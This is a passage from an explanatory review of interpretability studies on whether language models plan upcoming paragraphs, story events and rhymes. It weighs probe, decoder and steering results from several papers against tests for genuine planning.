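| Source of the text | Similarity to the real paragraph | Related subject or closer | Shared details with some supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – |
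| Continuation decoder | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| First five tokens | 0.50 | 55% | 17% |
| Autoencoder decoder | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Written again with all earlier text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |
| Real paragraph passed through SONAR | 0.94 | – | – |

The autoencoder decoder was better at keeping the subject, while the continuation decoder was better at details. When the real paragraph was advice on understanding migraine triggers, the autoencoder decoder wrote a repetitive paragraph about migraine symptoms, and the continuation decoder wrote a fluent one about sleep. For a report on a poetry conference, the continuation decoder kept the kind of paragraph but lost the subject, writing a template with placeholders such as "[Year]" and "[Location]".

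The scores depend heavily on the texts. With the embedding model from the 2024 experiment, the continuation decoder had a similarity of 0.33, compared with 0.79 for the same method on the 2024 texts. The models also differed, but the 2024 paragraphs were probably much easier to identify, since two real tokens gave a similarity of 0.70 there, while five gave only 0.44 here.

Matching the five-token score also doesn't mean that the hidden states contain the next five tokens. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) trained linear probes to predict the exact tokens that models would write after passages of general text. Accuracy fell with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a guess based on word frequency. The states at a paragraph break probably contain more information about the next paragraph's subject than about its wording.

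### The next paragraph or the whole document?

The five-token comparison favours the decoders in one respect. The hidden states at a break can carry information from the title, the list of topics and every earlier paragraph, whereas a model given only "Understanding your migraine triggers is" has no other information about the document.

A decoder that recovered only the document's general subject would therefore score quite well. In the volcano passage, a decoded paragraph about the aftermath of an eruption would partly match the real second paragraph, even if it never mentioned insurance. Slow-changing topic features could produce this overlap even if the model held nothing specific to the next paragraph.

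One useful control would be to compare the decoded text with other paragraphs from the same document. If it resembled the previous paragraph as closely as the next one, the decoder would be picking up the document's subject. Another would be to train the same linear probe on an embedding of the earlier text instead of on hidden states. Pochinkov and colleagues report neither control, so their results do not meet test 1. They acknowledge that a sufficiently complex probe might infer plans that the model does not have.

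### Double line breaks as a formatting habit

*ParaScopes* counts any text between two double line breaks as a "paragraph". Chat models also put double line breaks around headings, list items and blocks of code, so the about ten million "paragraphs" in the million texts include the title of a pumpkin soup recipe. In one published example, the real text was a quotation from a company president, but the continuation decoder produced only the heading "Expected outcomes:". Some of what a decoder recovers at a break may therefore be the format of what follows, such as a heading or a list, rather than the content of a paragraph.

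Llama 3 also combines a full stop and a double line break into a single token, so the same hidden state corresponds to the end of both the sentence and the paragraph. To meet test 2, researchers would have to show that this state differs from the state at a full stop inside a paragraph, for example by carrying information about several sentences instead of one.

Models represent what kind of text they are reading. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) divided generated texts into chunks, mostly at double line breaks, and labelled each as instructions, explanation, speech, narrative or code. They averaged Mistral-7B's internal activity over each chunk and trained simple classifiers on the averages. The best F1 score was 0.98 on these chunks and 0.71 on a collection of web pages with eight overlapping categories, such as news, opinion and personal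 blogs. On both datasets, classifiers did worse on a copy of Mistral with random weights.

These scores concern text the model has already read, so they aren't evidence about the next chunk. Code and speech are also easy to recognise from vocabulary and punctuation, and the study had no text-only baseline. Its method could still help with the formatting problem if a classifier were trained on the hidden state at a break to predict whether prose, a list or code comes next. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues leave this extension to future work.

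### When the information appears

In another experiment, Pochinkov and colleagues tested whether information about the next paragraph is already present before the break. They returned to Gemma 2 9B, which has separate tokens for the full stop and the double line break. The prompts asked for a paragraph on each of two topics and told the model not to name them, so that the first word would not give the topic away. The researchers applied the continuation decoder to each token within ten positions of the break and generated 64 texts per position.

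Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The rise after the break is expected, since those tokens belong to the new paragraph. Before the break, the decoder's output showed little trace of the second topic, even though the prompt had specified it from the start and the model could have used it at every token of the first paragraph.

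However, the continuation decoder may miss information in earlier tokens. A hidden state from the middle of a paragraph makes the copy continue that paragraph, even if the state also contains information about the next one. A probe trained to identify the second topic from these hidden states would be a better test.

The researchers also inserted double line breaks in the wrong places. A break inserted five tokens before the real one gave a similarity of 0.45 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.12 for ordinary tokens in that region. A break inserted five tokens after the real one gave 0.31. This suggests that the double line break itself can prompt the model to bring in the next topic, even in the middle of a sentence. At the real break, where the insertion changes nothing, the first experiment gave 0.48 and the second gave 0.62, so the two are not fully comparable. The effect also varied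 widely, and Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that it occurs only in some cases.

These results partly meet test 3, because the signal changes at the break and can follow the break when it moves. They also suggest that the model responds to a formatting token, which is different from recognising that a paragraph is complete.

Researchers also tested which layers most affect the next paragraph's topic. Later tokens attend to the break separately in each layer, so the lower layers' states from one text can be combined with the upper layers' states from another. Both texts began with a paragraph on cleaning a house, and the next paragraph was about either kidney disease or monster trucks. The first 25 of Gemma's 42 layers had little effect on which topic the copy wrote about. Layers 25 to 35 had the most effect, changing the similarity by 0.15 to 0.25. The final layer changed it by about 0.1,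 probably because it determines the first token. The experiment used only one pair of topics, but the autoencoder's probe also worked about as well without the first half of Llama's layers.

### Outlines of whole documents

If a model plans a whole document, its hidden states should contain an outline before it starts writing. Pochinkov and colleagues had a larger Llama model summarise each finished text as an outline of a few points. They trained a linear probe to predict the outline's SONAR vector from the hidden states at the line break that ends the prompt.

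The decoded outlines had at least a related subject in 54% of cases, but only 24% shared even minimal details with the real outline. An outline about *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species, became one about small dinosaurs. A decoded outline about college costs ended by repeating "Increased Expenditure" more than a dozen times.

The prompt had listed the topics, so the matches in subject are only weak evidence of an outline. The poor details count slightly against one. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that the model either has no outline or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read, and they lean towards the first because of the timing results. SONAR works best on short passages, so it may also be a poor tool for this task.

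### Kinds of events in a story

Jung and colleagues gave only the instruction "Write a long story", so the prompt did not name the topic in advance. A language model marked 23,355 important events in the 2,000 stories and labelled each with one or more types, such as a change between characters. The probes predicted the types of later events from the hidden state at the end of each event.

The table gives the average precision of predictions for the next event, where 1 is a perfect score. The text-only column shows the better of two predictors that used embeddings of the story so far.

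| Model | Constant guess | Text only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.473 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, 24 billion | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

Four events ahead, predictions from hidden states still scored 0.075 to 0.160 higher than the constant guess. But they no longer reliably outperformed predictions from the text alone, and in three of the four models the text-only predictor scored slightly higher. General features of a story could explain predictions this far ahead. For example, many later events in a story about a family quarrel will involve changes between characters, whether or not the hidden states already specify any of those events.

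The advantage for the next event is better evidence that the model holds information about the future, and these results come closer to meeting test 1 than those from paragraph breaks. But the gap between one event and the next averaged only 344 characters, or roughly 60 words, so the next event often starts within a paragraph's length. The text-only predictors also used embeddings from a different model, which may not capture patterns specific to the model writing the story. Probing a second language model as it read the same story would show how much of the advantage is specific to the model that wrote it.

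Jung and colleagues steered OLMo along the probe's direction for changes between characters. Strong steering one way raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and strong steering the opposite way lowered it by 24. Steering equally strongly along a random direction lowered it by 7. In Gemma, stronger steering lowered the share both ways and eventually made every story incoherent.

The OLMo result partly meets test 4 for types of event. It doesn't show that the hidden state at the end of one event determines the next event, because the researchers steered at every token. Steering also changed how often the other types of event occurred, so it didn't isolate one type.

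### Plans and correlations

A hidden state can predict later text without being a plan for it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, but continuing the sequence doesn't require planning. They count a representation as a plan only if it meets two causal conditions:

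- **Forward:** It causes the model to produce a particular word or idea later.
- **Backward:** It also causes the model to write something beforehand that prepares for that word or idea.

The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after that is likely to be "accountant". In Qwen3 14B, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely, so the model's choice of article depended on a noun it had not yet written.

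In the volcano passage, a plan to discuss insurance would have to raise the probability of both the word "insurance" and an opening that leads to it, such as "However, few residents held". A model could write the same sentence without a plan by choosing "However" because a contrast was likely, then "few residents", and only then what the residents lacked.

Hanna and Ameisen argue that decoding the topic of an upcoming paragraph is not enough to show planning. The LessWrong account of *ParaScopes* describes the evidence for explicit planning in Llama as weak and finds better support for "implicit steering", in which a model follows well-learned patterns step by step without representing where they lead.

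Copying the hidden state at a paragraph break into an empty prompt changes what the model writes, which partly meets test 4 for the next paragraph's topic. But an empty prompt gives the model no other information about the topic. In ordinary writing, later tokens can attend directly to the instructions and earlier paragraphs, so the model might not use the information stored at the break.

In their main experiment, Ma and Rui gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet. They replaced the hidden states at either the line's last word or the line break with those from a line with a different rhyme, and left the rest of the line in place. The table shows how often the model's second line rhymed with the other line instead.

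| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the model's state at the line break. But replacing that state had almost no effect in 13 of the 14 models tested, because they used the last word before the break when producing the rhyme. Only Gemma 3 27B used the rhyme information at the line break, which five attention heads had copied there from the last word. Each result comes from only five pairs of lines, but the difference between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is large.

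Even a model that uses such information may not plan backward, choosing earlier words to lead up to a later one. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme, the models often produced it, but the preceding words did not make the rhyme any easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen report that an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found both forward and backward planning. A feature for "rabbit" controlled the rhyme and shaped the words leading up to it, which described a "starving" hunger.

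The equivalent experiment for paragraphs would replace the hidden states at the break while leaving the instructions and the first paragraph in place. If the model still wrote about the original topic, the information at the break would be largely redundant. If it switched topics, researchers could check whether the opening words also changed to lead into the new one. The largest model in the paragraph-break experiments had 9 billion parameters, so the result might well differ in current models.
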